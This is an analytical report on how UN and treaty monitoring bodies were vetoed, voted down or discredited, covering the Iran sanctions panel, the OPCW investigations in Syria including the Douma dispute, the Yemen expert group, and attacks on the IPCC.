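The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran suspended UN sanctions but included a way to bring them back, known as snapback. If a party to the deal complained that Iran was breaking it, the old sanctions would return unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them suspended. Vetoing that resolution would let the sanctions return, so Russia could not use its veto to stop them.

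France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. The Security Council failed to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief, and the UN Secretariat considers the sanctions to have been back in force since 27 September 2025, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. On that view, the committee overseeing the sanctions and its panel of experts also returned. Russia and China argue that the three European states had no standing to trigger snapback, and that all the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025, when the arrangement was originally due to expire, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

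For the first year, Russia and China could stop the panel without a veto because the committee appoints experts by consensus. In April 2026 they rejected the Secretariat's candidates. Their dispute with the other members also left the committee without a chair. In March the United States, which held the Council's rotating presidency, took on the chair's functions and drafted a report on the committee's work. Russia and China objected to that too, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). The committee did consider nine requests for exemptions from asset freezes. No member formally objected to them, though Russia and China wrote each time that they did not recognise the committee.

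The majority could still hold meetings, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. In both March and June 2026, the Council voted 11 to 2, over Russian and Chinese objections, to discuss the committee's work, but without experts it had little new evidence to consider.

At the June meeting Liberia, an elected member of the Council, proposed that the Council ask the Secretary-General to set up temporary reporting by the UN Secretariat while the parties negotiated over Iran's nuclear programme and regional security. This plan could draw on the Secretariat's existing staff, and nobody would have to approve individual experts. The Secretary-General was also already reporting to the Council twice a year on the nuclear deal. But Russia and China could veto the request if it took the form of a substantive resolution. Russia had also told the same meeting that the Secretariat's position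 on the sanctions was "erroneous and unlawful", so it would probably have rejected any report the Secretariat wrote.

The Council still had no experts on Iran in September, according to *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026). The panel's mandate was due to expire on the 26th, and on the 17th the United States put a one-year extension to a vote. Eleven members voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it. The committee itself has no end date, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*, so in the Western view it continues without a panel, as the North Korea committee does.

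The American delegate said that Russia and China wanted to stifle reporting on their own dealings with Iran. They might well have feared such reporting, but this panel had not written anything, and their stated objection was a legal one that deserves an answer on its merits. The effect of the consensus rule is harder to defend, because it let two members' reading of the law prevail over that of eleven others and the Secretariat. Russia and China had no right to keep the panel empty if snapback was valid, but the panel had no legal basis if it was not, and the Council had no agreed way to settle the question.

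After the vote, the United States said it would stop trying to set up the panel through the committee, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. Massoud (2026) reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* that by 1 October the United States was pushing for a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions. Newsday's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) mentions a possible team on the North Korean model that would include the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Such a team would have an even harder time looking impartial than the MSMT does, because the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026 and the three European states triggered the disputed snapback.

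### Syria: the same power in a different forum

In August 2015 the Security Council voted unanimously to create the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. The existing Fact-Finding Mission had no authority to do this. By late 2016 the mechanism had blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for a mustard gas attack. Russia disputed some of these findings but voted that November to renew the mechanism's mandate for another year.

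In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. On 24 October, two days before the investigators delivered their report on the attack, Russia vetoed another renewal of the investigation, arguing that the Security Council should read the report first. The report held the Syrian government responsible. In mid-November Russia vetoed an American draft to extend the investigation. A day later it vetoed a Japanese draft to extend it by just 30 days, and the investigation then closed.

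Some of Russia's criticism was specific. The investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun, which they considered too dangerous, and they took no samples when they went to the Syrian air base at the centre of the allegations. A Russian draft would have continued the investigation but required it to revisit its findings on the attack. That was a more serious proposal than anything Russia offered on the North Korea panel, although it would have reopened only the conclusion Russia disliked. The veto of the Japanese draft is hard to reconcile with a wish for better evidence, since 30 more days would have given the Council time to negotiate over these complaints.

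OPCW members then took the matter to their own organisation, where Russia has no veto. At a special session in June 2018, they voted 82 to 24 to have it identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, exceeding the two-thirds majority that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. The decision covered attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed or thought likely and on which the joint investigation had not reported. The Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later.

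Russia maintained that the convention gives the OPCW no power to assign blame and that only the Security Council could do so. This argument had some basis, since the convention does not mention an attribution team. Supporters of the decision replied that member states may act to ensure compliance with the treaty, and that it makes little sense to ban a weapon while forbidding the organisation in charge to say who used it. Russia lost the vote but has never accepted the team's authority.

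The team's first report, in April 2020, blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in 2017. The team later assigned blame for other attacks, including the one on Douma. Bashar al-Assad's government refused to let the team into Syria, but in April 2021 OPCW members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. This penalty was mild, but it was more than the Security Council, where Russia could protect Syria, had imposed over the attacks.

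### Yemen: ended by majority vote

A forum in which no member has a veto can also close a panel. In 2017 the Human Rights Council, a UN body whose 47 elected members decide by simple majority, created the Group of Eminent International and Regional Experts on Yemen, which was separate from the Security Council's sanctions panel. The group investigated abuses by all sides in the war and concluded that the Saudi-led coalition, the Yemeni government and the Houthi rebels might all have committed war crimes. After its first report, the coalition and the Yemeni government stopped cooperating, and the group had to work from outside the country.

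The Human Rights Council renewed the group's mandate in 2020 by 22 votes to 12, with 12 abstentions. In October 2021 it rejected another renewal by 21 votes to 18, with seven abstentions. This was the first time in its 15-year history that the Council had voted down a draft resolution. Saudi Arabia was not a member, so it had no vote.

Two months later the Guardian reported, citing unnamed officials and diplomats, that Saudi Arabia had used threats and incentives to win the vote. It had allegedly warned Indonesia that Indonesian Muslims might face obstacles in travelling to Mecca. Indonesia, Togo, Bangladesh and Senegal moved from abstaining in 2020 to voting against in 2021. Had those four abstained again, the renewal would have passed by 18 votes to 17. Their switch is well documented and decided the result, but the evidence about why they switched is weaker because it rests largely on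 anonymous accounts. The Human Rights Council's membership had also changed since the 2020 vote, with Russia and China joining in January 2021 and both voting against.

Campaigners asked the UN General Assembly to create a new investigation, but it did not. The Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organisation, reported 823 civilian casualties in the four months before the group's mandate ended and 1,535 in the four months after. Part of the rise may have come from the warring sides feeling freer without outside scrutiny, but the fighting also escalated that winter, and casualties fell after a truce in April 2022 although the experts had not returned.

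### What the replacements kept and lost

| Body | Access | Independence | Acceptance | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSMT, North Korea | Member governments' information and open sources | Eleven governments run it | North Korea rejects it; some Council members doubt its authority | Three reports, with some new national and EU sanctions |
| UN panel, Iran | None, as it never started work | Untested; Russia and China blocked the candidates | Eleven of 15 Council members supported renewal | No reports |
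| OPCW attribution team, Syria | Assad's government kept it out | International staff of a treaty body | Large majority of voting members; Russia rejects it | Named perpetrators; Syria lost its voting rights |
| UN expert group, Yemen | Shut out after its first report | Experts appointed through the UN | Lost its majority in 2021 | Findings against all sides, then no successor |

The bodies that did any work differed least in their access. All of them, like the Panel of Experts on North Korea, had to work largely without the cooperation of the governments they were investigating. A replacement can therefore gather evidence nearly as good as the original's if its members have good intelligence or can reach witnesses and samples outside the country.

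Independence and acceptance are harder to rebuild. The OPCW team did best because the OPCW already existed, with laboratories, trained staff and a treaty that let a large majority overrule Russia. No equivalent organisation existed for the North Korea sanctions, so the eleven governments had to start from nothing and ask others to trust them. Majority voting kept the Syria investigation going but ended the one in Yemen, so it does not alone explain why the OPCW team did best. The size of the majority also matters. Four governments were enough to change the result on Yemen, while blocking the OPCW decision would have required about 12 of its 82 supporters to vote against it.

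Even a successful replacement takes time. The MSMT's first report came thirteen months after the Panel of Experts ended. The OPCW team's first finding on Syria came almost two and a half years after the joint investigation ended. A government that closes a panel may gain a similar delay, although other bodies can still publish findings in the meantime. After the joint investigation closed, the Fact-Finding Mission kept reporting on Syria, and a separate UN commission of inquiry blamed government forces for chlorine attacks in 2018.

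## What was the dispute over the Douma chemical weapons investigation?

In January 2023 the OPCW's attribution team blamed the Syrian air force for a chlorine attack that had killed 43 people in the town of Douma almost five years earlier. By then two former OPCW inspectors had challenged the organisation's first report on the attack, and Russia and Syria had used their leaked documents to argue that rebels had staged it. The dispute was over whether people should believe the investigation, which nobody closed or defunded. It is hard to judge because the inspectors asked some good questions, which governments then used for their own ends.

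### The attack and the delayed visit

In April 2018 Douma, about 10 kilometres north-east of Damascus, was the last rebel-held town in eastern Ghouta, an area that Syrian government forces had besieged for five years. According to the attribution team's report (OPCW, 2023), talks between Russia and Jaysh al-Islam, the armed group that held the town, broke down on 6 April and heavy air strikes resumed. On the evening of 7 April, people sheltering in an apartment building began to choke. Rescuers found dozens of bodies on its floors and stairs, and a yellow gas cylinder on its roof terrace with its nose in a hole in the concrete. In a second building, which was empty at the time, a similar cylinder lay on a bed in a room with a hole in the roof. Jaysh al-Islam negotiated its surrender the next morning.

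Five governments took positions on whether there had been a chemical attack before inspectors from the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had collected any samples. Syria and Russia denied that there had been one. The United States, Britain and France were confident that there had, and bombed Syrian military sites in response on 14 April, the day the inspectors entered the country.

The inspectors did not reach the first building until 21 April. The OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2019) explains that Syrian and Russian officials had warned of mines and of fighters still hiding in the town. UN security staff agreed, and when they visited the sites on 18 April, they came under fire and a grenade went off at the building with the rooftop cylinder. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Confirms Chlorine Use. It’s Time to Assign Blame* mentions likely Russian and Syrian attempts to impede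 the investigation, but the delay alone does not prove that there were any.

The inspectors lost evidence because of the delay. Residents had buried the dead, so nobody carried out autopsies. The mission asked about exhuming bodies, Syria replied with a list of conditions, and the mission dropped the idea because so much time had passed. Russian officers had toured the first building on 9 April. Between 8 and 21 April, someone turned over the rooftop cylinder and removed most of the metal frame lying next to it.

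As in its other cases, the mission was not allowed to say who was responsible, which caused trouble later. Only Syrian and Russian aircraft were flying over Douma that evening, so concluding that the cylinders had fallen from the air would have come close to naming the culprit.

### What the inspectors found

The mission published an interim report in July 2018. By then it had tested only 29 of its 129 samples, and the results indicated possible chlorine use but showed no sign of sarin, according to al-bab's *OPCW finds possible use of chlorine, no evidence of sarin, in Douma* (2018). The mission published its final report on 1 March 2019.

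Laboratories found that samples from both buildings contained organic compounds that had reacted with chlorine and do not occur in nature. The mission concluded that the objects had touched something containing "reactive chlorine", a term that includes both chlorine gas and household bleach. These compounds alone therefore could not show whether the source was a gas attack or bleach. The laboratories found no nerve agent in the samples they tested, including blood plasma from survivors.

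The two cylinders were industrial ones made for pressurised gas, each about 1.4 metres long. The mission thought it "possible" that they were the source of the chlorine. It commissioned three engineering studies to find out whether they had made the holes. The OPCW (2019) says in its reply to Syria's objections that the experts came from three countries, worked from the mission's photographs and measurements, and used different methods to model a steel cylinder hitting reinforced concrete. They found that the damage on the roof terrace was consistent with an impact by the cylinder found there. At the second building, the modelled hole matched the real one, and the cylinder could have reached the bed after hitting the floor.

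The mission interviewed 39 people, 13 of them in Damascus and the rest in places it did not name. Witnesses put the number of dead at 43. Bellingcat, a group that investigates events using public videos and photographs, had counted at least 34 bodies in the building from such images, according to its article *The OPCW FFM's Report on the April 7th 2018 Douma Chemical Attack* (2019). The symptoms and how quickly they appeared suggested that people had inhaled an irritant or poison. But the mission wrote that, without autopsies or samples from the dead, it could not link the symptoms to a specific chemical.

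The final report of the OPCW's fact-finding mission concluded that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and that the chemical was likely chlorine gas. This finding depended on the evidence taken together. Someone could have splashed bleach around, moved bodies or carried a cylinder upstairs, but was unlikely to have done all of this without leaving a trace.

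Critics therefore wanted the mission to test the staging theory openly. *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* objects that the inspectors considered no competing explanation and merged all the testimony into one account without analysing the discrepancies. When Syria made similar complaints, the OPCW replied that a composite summary protected witnesses. It did protect them, and witnesses in Syria needed protection, but it also made it hard for readers to tell how many witnesses disagreed with the majority, or about what.

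### Were the cylinders dropped or placed by hand?

Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, had worked at the mission's command post in Damascus and helped take measurements at one of the sites. In May 2019 the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of mostly British academics, published on its website a summary of his engineering assessment, which he had dated two days before the final report. Henderson thought there was "a higher probability that both cylinders were manually placed" than that they had fallen from aircraft. The OPCW gave its first detailed technical reply more than three and a half years later, in the attribution team's report.

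In his calculations for the roof terrace, Henderson assumed that the cylinder had fallen at least 500 metres. From that height it should have gone right through the concrete, but it had stopped in the hole, so he concluded that someone had probably put it in an existing crater.

The assumed height matters a great deal. Without air resistance, an object dropped from a height *h* lands at a speed of √(2*gh*), where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. A fall of 500 metres gives about 99 metres per second and a fall of 175 metres about 59, so the longer fall delivers nearly three times as much energy. The attribution team's experts calculated that a cylinder hitting the terrace nose-down at about 55 metres per second, after a fall of roughly 175 metres, would make a hole like the one in the photographs. They pointed out that Henderson had given no reason for his 500-metre minimum. His results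 counted only against a high drop, so the experts' reply to his calculation is convincing.

Another question is whether a Syrian helicopter would have flown that low over a rebel town. Russia told the OPCW that Syrian helicopters stayed above 2,000 metres over populated areas to avoid being shot at. The attribution team had itself written, about an earlier daytime attack, that flying at about 4,000 metres would reduce the danger. It replied that the Douma attack took place after sunset, and that the pilots and analysts it consulted considered a height of up to 1,000 metres well within the helicopter's capabilities. A crew could therefore have flown that low, but the team inferred the height from the damage and had no direct evidence of it.

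Henderson also thought that a mortar shell or rocket had probably made the hole in the terrace, partly because he had seen similar craters on roofs nearby. The attribution team's experts, however, found none of the fragment marks that an explosion there should have left, and they traced the soot to a fire that someone had lit in the room below after the attack. They also noted that the steel bars in the concrete bent inwards, but a shell landing on the roof could have bent them the same way. The team did not discuss the neighbouring craters.

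At the second building, Henderson could not see how the cylinder had fitted through the hole in the roof with its valve intact. The hole was 166 centimetres long. The team estimated that the cylinder and its frame measured 167.5 centimetres before the impact and about 150 afterwards, because the fins had bent and the tail of the frame had torn. If these estimates are right, the hole was long enough for the cylinder and frame to pass through.

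He also doubted that the cylinder could have bounced onto the bed, which stood across the room from the hole. The team's answer on this point is weaker. Its experts called it possible that the cylinder had lost most of its speed in the roof, turned over, bounced off the floor and landed on the bed facing the other way. They pointed to a broken shower unit and a wardrobe damaged only at the top, but could not see any mark on the floor under the rubble. A possible path is enough to refute the claim that the cylinder could not have reached the bed, but it is not evidence that the cylinder took that path.

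The team's almost 80,000 simulated trajectories have a similar limit. They show that a low drop can produce both the damage from a nose-down impact on the terrace and the damage from a flat impact on the bedroom roof. But the result is so sensitive to how the cylinder leaves the aircraft that no model could reconstruct what happened that night. In one pair of runs, changing the cylinder's starting angle from 101 to 105 degrees turned a flat landing into a nose-down one.

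The theory that someone placed the cylinders by hand has larger gaps. Each cylinder and its frame weighed about 300 kilograms when full. Someone would have had to get one up several flights of stairs in each of two buildings, under bombardment, without anyone filming or reporting it. The paint on the rooftop cylinder had a grid of marks matching a metal mesh on the terrace, which suggests the cylinder hit the mesh at speed. A video from shortly after the attack shows what appears to be white frost on the end of the cylinder, which forms when liquefied gas escapes quickly. The team also tested whether someone could have pushed a cylinder off a neighbouring roof. Only the second building had a taller neighbour, and a replica dropped from 16 metres did not break through the concrete. Henderson's assessment covered only the cylinders and did not explain how 43 people had died.

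The OPCW has never published the three engineering studies from 2018, so nobody outside it can check them. The attribution team summarised them and disclosed that the experts disagreed about how far the rooftop cylinder had fallen, because it may have struck a wall first. All the experts thought it had come from above. A government that sanctions or bombs Syria partly because of such work ought to want it published, and the OPCW could have published the studies without the experts' names.

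### Traces of chlorine and symptoms

The other dissenter, whom the OPCW calls Inspector B, helped draft the interim report. In an email of 22 June 2018, which WikiLeaks published in November 2019, he complained to a senior official about changes to the draft. The new version said there was sufficient evidence that chlorine, or another chemical containing it, had probably come out of the cylinders. It called the levels of chlorinated compounds "high", although most were in parts per billion and some were as low as one or two. It also left out the inspectors' discussion of symptoms that did not fit chlorine. He wanted his own observations attached if the OPCW published the new version.

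He won much of this argument. Bellingcat (2020) posted a leaked copy of the redacted draft, which readers can compare with the interim report that the OPCW published two weeks after his email. The interim report did not claim that chlorine had probably come from the cylinders, and according to the OPCW, Inspector B confirmed in writing that he agreed with it. The final report described the cylinders only as a possible source and did not call the levels high. But it did conclude that the chemical was likely chlorine gas, and by then he had left the organisation.

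The attribution team tried to show that the chlorine in the samples came from gas and not bleach. Chlorine attaches to phenols, a family of organic compounds, one atom at a time, and each atom makes the next harder to add. Bleach can produce a phenol with three chlorine atoms. Adding a fourth takes a high concentration of chlorine gas, according to the chemist the team consulted, and nobody had documented bleach doing it. Laboratories found the four-chlorine compound in concrete from the room under the rooftop cylinder, and in a pillow cover and paint chips from the bedroom. Some wood preservatives also contain this compound, but always alongside a five-chlorine compound that was missing from these samples.

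The compounds were also where gas would have left them. Samples from the room under the cylinder and the edge of the crater contained the more heavily chlorinated phenols, concrete across the street contained only the lighter ones, and a control sample taken 20 metres from the entrance had none at reportable levels. At both buildings, conifer wood contained two compounds that no single chemical except chlorine gas produces together. In theory, someone could have imitated this by treating the wood with acid and bleach in turn and rinsing it in between. But they would have needed to know about a chemical signature that was not yet widely known even among scientists, and to guess which pieces of wood the inspectors would take.

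This is the strongest new evidence in the 2023 report, but the custody of one sample is a weak point. A third party collected the concrete with the four-chlorine compound on 8 April, and a laboratory did not receive it until late July. The team says it reconstructed who had held the sample in between. The case does not depend on that sample, since the inspectors collected the pillow cover, the paint and the wood themselves.

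Inspector B's point about concentrations was only partly answered. Low levels do not refute the finding, because trace amounts of the right compound in the right place can still be good evidence. But the team did not publish the measured concentrations, so outside chemists cannot check how sharply the levels fell with distance or how far they exceeded ordinary contamination.

It was harder to explain how chlorine could have caused the victims' symptoms. Chlorine smells strongly and irritates the eyes and throat, so people usually try to escape it. But in Douma many victims seemed to have collapsed quickly and close together, with heavy foam around the mouth. According to minutes that WikiLeaks published, OPCW staff consulted toxicologists in June 2018, who saw no correlation between these symptoms and chlorine.

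The attribution team gave anonymised accounts from 55 people to a toxicologist who had not worked on the case, and obtained two computer models of how the gas had spread. Chlorine is about two and a half times as heavy as air, so it would have flowed down from the roof into the building. In the models, all floors reached a lethal concentration within three minutes, and people on the third floor had about 20 seconds to get out. The team put the concentration at 1,000 parts per million or more, and anything over 400 parts per million kills within minutes. Many of the dead had apparently climbed towards the gas. Syrians had learned to leave basements during chemical attacks, because heavy gases sink, and the people in this shelter did not know that the cylinder was on the roof.

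This explains the position of the bodies and how quickly the victims were overcome, but it fits other medical evidence less well. The team attributed contorted limbs and loss of bladder control to seizures from lack of oxygen. It also recorded constricted pupils, a classic sign of nerve agent exposure, without explaining how chlorine would have caused them. It admitted that none of the symptoms was unique to chlorine and relied on the rest of the evidence to identify the gas. It did not mention the toxicologists consulted in June 2018 or say why its own expert had reached a different view from theirs.

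The team also considered whether someone had brought the bodies from elsewhere. It saw no wounds on them in the videos, and rescuers were carrying out fully stiffened bodies in the early hours of 8 April, which meant that the victims had been dead for no more than about 9 to 16 hours. This rules out older corpses, but the victims could still have died elsewhere within those hours. They would have had to die without visible injuries during a day of air strikes.

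### The inquiry into the inspectors

Until 2023, the OPCW's main public response to the leaks was to investigate the people involved. Its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) gives the result of a seven-month inquiry by outside investigators, who interviewed 29 people and reported to the organisation's deputy head. Henderson, whom the investigators called Inspector A, and Inspector B both refused to cooperate.

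The investigators made some serious findings. Henderson had kept working with university professors after the mission's leader told him not to contact outsiders, led them to believe that the OPCW had officially engaged them, and given them a USB drive containing highly protected files. He had also shown his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. Inspector B had continued to discuss confidential material with staff after leaving in August 2018. The OPCW had good reason to care about leaks, because witnesses in Syria were risking their lives by talking to it. But the investigators did not find enough evidence that either man had passed the assessment to the website.

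They also wrote that Henderson "was not a member" of the mission and had played a minor supporting role. Inspector B, they said, had been a member but had never left the command post in Damascus because he lacked the training to go into the field. Neither man had seen the evidence from the mission's last seven months, when it did most of its analysis. Henderson maintained that he had been part of the team, and complained that most of the people who wrote the final report had never been to Douma. The OPCW has not published a list of who wrote it.

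The point about missing evidence is fair, since Henderson had not seen the three outside studies and Inspector B had not seen the later laboratory results. But Henderson's job title has no bearing on whether his analysis of the cylinders was correct. The investigators were looking into confidentiality, so they did not check his calculations or ask whether the mission had handled Inspector B's objections properly. They also did not examine an inspector's claim, made to the journalist Jonathan Steele, that American officials came to OPCW headquarters in July 2018 to persuade the team that Syria had carried out a chlorine attack. If that happened, a government that had already bombed Syria over the alleged attack was trying to influence the findings.

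The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, said in May 2019 that Henderson's work had been set aside because it pointed towards attribution, which was outside the mission's mandate. He said Henderson had been told to give it to the new attribution team, which Henderson did. That was a sensible place to send it, but the explanation is hard to reconcile with the mission's decision to pay for three studies on the same question and use them in its report. In an internal email that WikiLeaks published in December 2019, a senior official ordered staff to remove all traces of Henderson's document from the OPCW's secure registry.

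After the inquiry, the OPCW promised more confidentiality training and a review of its code of conduct. It did not announce any new way for inspectors to record a technical disagreement, although Inspector B had asked for one in his email. If the OPCW had attached two pages of dissent, with a reply, to the report in March 2019, the leaks would have revealed much less.

### How governments and activists used the leaks

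Russia had reached its conclusion well before the leaks. On 9 April 2018 its officers in Syria announced that they had found no evidence of chemical weapons in Douma, and within days its foreign minister claimed "irrefutable evidence" that someone had staged the event. Russia rejected the March 2019 report and blamed the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue group in rebel areas, according to The National's *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma* (2019). In May 2019 Russia told the UN that it did not contest that the cylinders may have contained chlorine, but it still maintained that the event had been staged.

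Henderson's assessment suited this new position because it allowed for real chlorine in cylinders that somebody had carried upstairs. In January 2020 Russia arranged an informal meeting of Security Council members, where Henderson said by video that by July 2018 the inspectors who had gone to Douma had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had occurred. In October 2020 Russia invited José Bustani, whom the United States had pushed out as head of the OPCW in 2002, to brief the Council on the case, but other members voted not to hear him. They may have wanted to deny Russia a platform, but the vote let Russia claim that the West was afraid of a former head of the OPCW.

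WikiLeaks and the academics in the Working Group published documents that the OPCW had not, and much of what is known about the internal argument comes from those documents. But the leaks were selective, and most of the material came from the dissenters or supported them. Readers saw Henderson's summary without the three studies that contradicted it. The OPCW's secrecy was partly to blame, because it left its critics with the only detailed engineering document in public.

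Some of Russia's and Syria's technical objections deserved answers and got them. Syria asked who had supplied the blood samples, and the OPCW replied that the mission had taken four itself and received seven from witnesses. Syria also complained that the mission had not tested a yellow cylinder in a warehouse that rebels had used. The inspectors had judged it unsafe to touch the valve. Nobody ever sampled the cylinder, and the attribution team later said that it could not determine what was inside. Unlike the other two cylinders, it had a protective cap and no frame. Other objections were plainly wrong. Syria asked why a cylinder had not exploded "since it was equipped with a fuse and explosives", but the mission had never suggested that it was.

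When the attribution team asked Syria and Russia for evidence of staging, Syria did not reply, and Russia sent nothing and repeated that the team had no legal authority. Syria also never shared the results of the investigation it said it was conducting. In July 2021 it said that the two cylinders had been destroyed, reportedly in an air strike on the site where they were stored. Judged by whether they accepted a fair procedure and were willing to accept its result, the two governments were making a political attack, whatever the merits of Henderson's engineering. Henderson did better by these tests because he named specific faults and sent his work to the team that could check it.

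The attribution team based its finding on much more than the cylinders. It reviewed 70 samples and statements from 66 witnesses, and used flight observations to place at least five Mi-8/17 helicopters over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38. They had come from Dumayr airbase, where an elite Syrian unit known as the Tiger Forces had seven such helicopters. The team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that at least one of the helicopters had dropped both cylinders. It could not establish who gave the order. Two sources said that officers at the base had discussed using chlorine that evening, but the team did not rely on them because it could not corroborate their accounts well enough.

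The OPCW's loss of trust is difficult to measure. Most of its member states stood by it, as the vote against Syria in April 2021 showed. But the month before, several former OPCW officials had signed a public statement of concern about Douma that asked the organisation to let all its inspectors be heard. These former officials knew how inspections worked and had good reason to want the OPCW to succeed, so a finding that the inspectors had broken the rules was unlikely to satisfy them.

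### Evidence since the fall of Assad

After Bashar al-Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024, people in Douma could talk more freely. Later that month, two doctors and a nurse who had treated casualties told the news agency AFP that the government had forced them to give false testimony to international investigators, as Al-Monitor (2024) reported. National security officers had summoned them to Damascus. One doctor, Mohammed al-Hanash, was told that the officers knew where his family was. The other, Hassan Oyoun, said in Space War's version of the story that the interrogator's gun lay on the table, pointing at him. He understood that he was supposed to say there had been no chemical attack.

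The Fact-Finding Mission had heard from medical staff who said the casualties did not look like victims of a chemical attack, and Russia and Syria had brought witnesses to The Hague in April 2018 to deny that one had occurred. The new accounts give good reason to discount denials made while Assad was in power, though they do not show that all of these witnesses lied.

A father who lost four children in the attack gives a similar account in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak's *Chemical atrocities of ousted Assad regime*. He says that the authorities made him tell Syrian and Russian media that bombs had killed his family, and that they imprisoned him for 18 months. Other residents accuse the old government of destroying evidence.

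In January 2023, when Assad still seemed secure, the attribution team recorded reliable reports of threats against medical staff and rescuers. The claim of coercion therefore does not depend on testimony given after he fell, by witnesses who may have reasons to say what Syria's new rulers want to hear. These accounts make the staging story less credible, but they do not establish how the second cylinder reached the bed.

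Records from Dumayr airbase, if they survive, would test the attribution team's finding better than more engineering analysis, and Syria's new government could release them. The team had asked both Syria and Russia for official flight data from the evening of 7 April 2018 and received none. It passes its evidence to the IIIM, a UN body that preserves evidence of crimes in Syria for use in court. The IIIM's *Advancing Accountability for Chemical Weapons Crimes* describes new cooperation with Syrian government representatives, although the French case against Assad that it mentions concerns attacks in 2013.

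## Did attacks on the IPCC's credibility work?

Attacks on the IPCC's credibility have seldom stopped governments from using its reports. Their clearest lasting result has been better procedures at the IPCC. Public trust in climate scientists fell around the worst episode, in 2009 and 2010, but it is hard to say how much of the fall the attacks caused. As with Douma, the critics mixed fair points with false ones. Private groups and individuals led the earlier attacks, with help from a few governments, but since 2025 the main attacker has been the US government.

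### The 1996 accusations against Ben Santer

The IPCC's second assessment, published in June 1996, was the first to conclude that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". Chapter 8, whose lead author was the American climate scientist Ben Santer, set out that evidence. The parties to the UN climate treaty were to meet in Geneva that July, and there were rumours that the United States would drop its opposition to binding limits on emissions.

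The Global Climate Coalition, an energy industry lobby group, compared an October 1995 draft of the chapter with the published version and accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing". In *Revisions to Chapter 8*, an email to his fellow authors, Santer (1996) warned that the coalition had sent its nine-page analysis widely to the press. Nine days later Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, also complained in the Wall Street Journal that the authors had cut expressions of doubt after the IPCC had accepted the chapter (Seitz 1996, *A Major Deception on Global Warming*). One deleted sentence stated that none of the studies cited clearly tied the observed changes to greenhouse gases.

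Santer did change the chapter after governments accepted it at a meeting in Madrid in November 1995, and nobody reviewed the final version. But *The 1995 IPCC Report* (Edwards and Schneider, 1997) explains that reviewers and delegates had asked for changes and that a co-chair of the working group had authorised them. The US government's review had called it "essential" that the authors modify the text after Madrid. Santer removed a concluding summary because no other chapter had one, and the published chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. The journal *Nature* mostly rejected the coalition's charges, but thought the edits might have caused a "subtle shift" in favour of the report's broad conclusions.

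Schneider is not a neutral witness, since he helped to draft the disputed text and signed a public defence of Santer. Even so, he and Edwards concede to the critics that the IPCC's rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes to a chapter after its acceptance. Santer had therefore broken no rule, but the rules were too loose for a body whose findings mattered so much.

In their account of Madrid, Saudi Arabia led the opposition to the chapter, and its delegates often raised objections soon after receiving notes from the coalition's representative. Kenya's delegate wanted to drop the chapter. The chair asked the objectors to work out new wording with the chapter's authors. The Saudis sent nobody, and then objected to the revised text too. The Kenyan delegate, a trained scientist, sat with the authors for hours and told the full meeting that they had convinced him.

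None of the 96 countries represented at Madrid backed the accusations against Santer. On 17 July 1996 an American official, Tim Wirth, told the Geneva conference that the United States now supported a binding target, and quoted the IPCC report at length. The attack had failed to discredit the report with the government that mattered most. But Santer spent most of his summer answering the charges. The Wall Street Journal edited a reply from him and 40 other scientists before printing it, as a marked copy in the *BAMS Open Letter* shows.

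The IPCC revised its rules in 1999, probably in part because of the dispute. It introduced review editors, who check how authors deal with comments, and the present limits on changing a chapter after acceptance.

### The stolen emails of 2009

In November 2009, less than three weeks before the Copenhagen climate conference, someone copied more than 1,000 emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia and put them online. The unit compiles one of the main records of global temperature, and several of the scientists in the correspondence had written for the IPCC. Police closed their investigation in 2012 without identifying the hackers, so it is not known whether a government was behind the theft.

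The most famous phrase, "hide the decline", came from a 1999 email by Phil Jones, the unit's director. The decline was in a set of tree-ring measurements that tracked thermometer readings until about 1960 and then diverged from them, but many people thought Jones was hiding a fall in global temperatures. For the cover of a World Meteorological Organization publication, he had joined thermometer data to the tree-ring curve without saying so on the graph. Scientists had discussed the divergence openly in journals, but the graph was still misleading because readers could not see that the tree rings had stopped matching the temperatures.

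In another email, from 2004, Jones said that he and a colleague would keep two papers out of the next IPCC report, even if they had to "redefine what the peer-review literature is". The report discussed both papers, though Ross McKitrick, an economist who had co-written one of them, complained that early drafts had left it out. Jones may have been venting, but his email gave outsiders good reason to wonder whether he would fairly judge papers he was supposed to assess.

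The critics' strongest complaint was about secrecy. Jones had asked colleagues to delete emails about the IPCC's fourth assessment after someone requested them under Britain's freedom of information law. The information regulator said the university had not handled requests properly, though too much time had passed for a prosecution.

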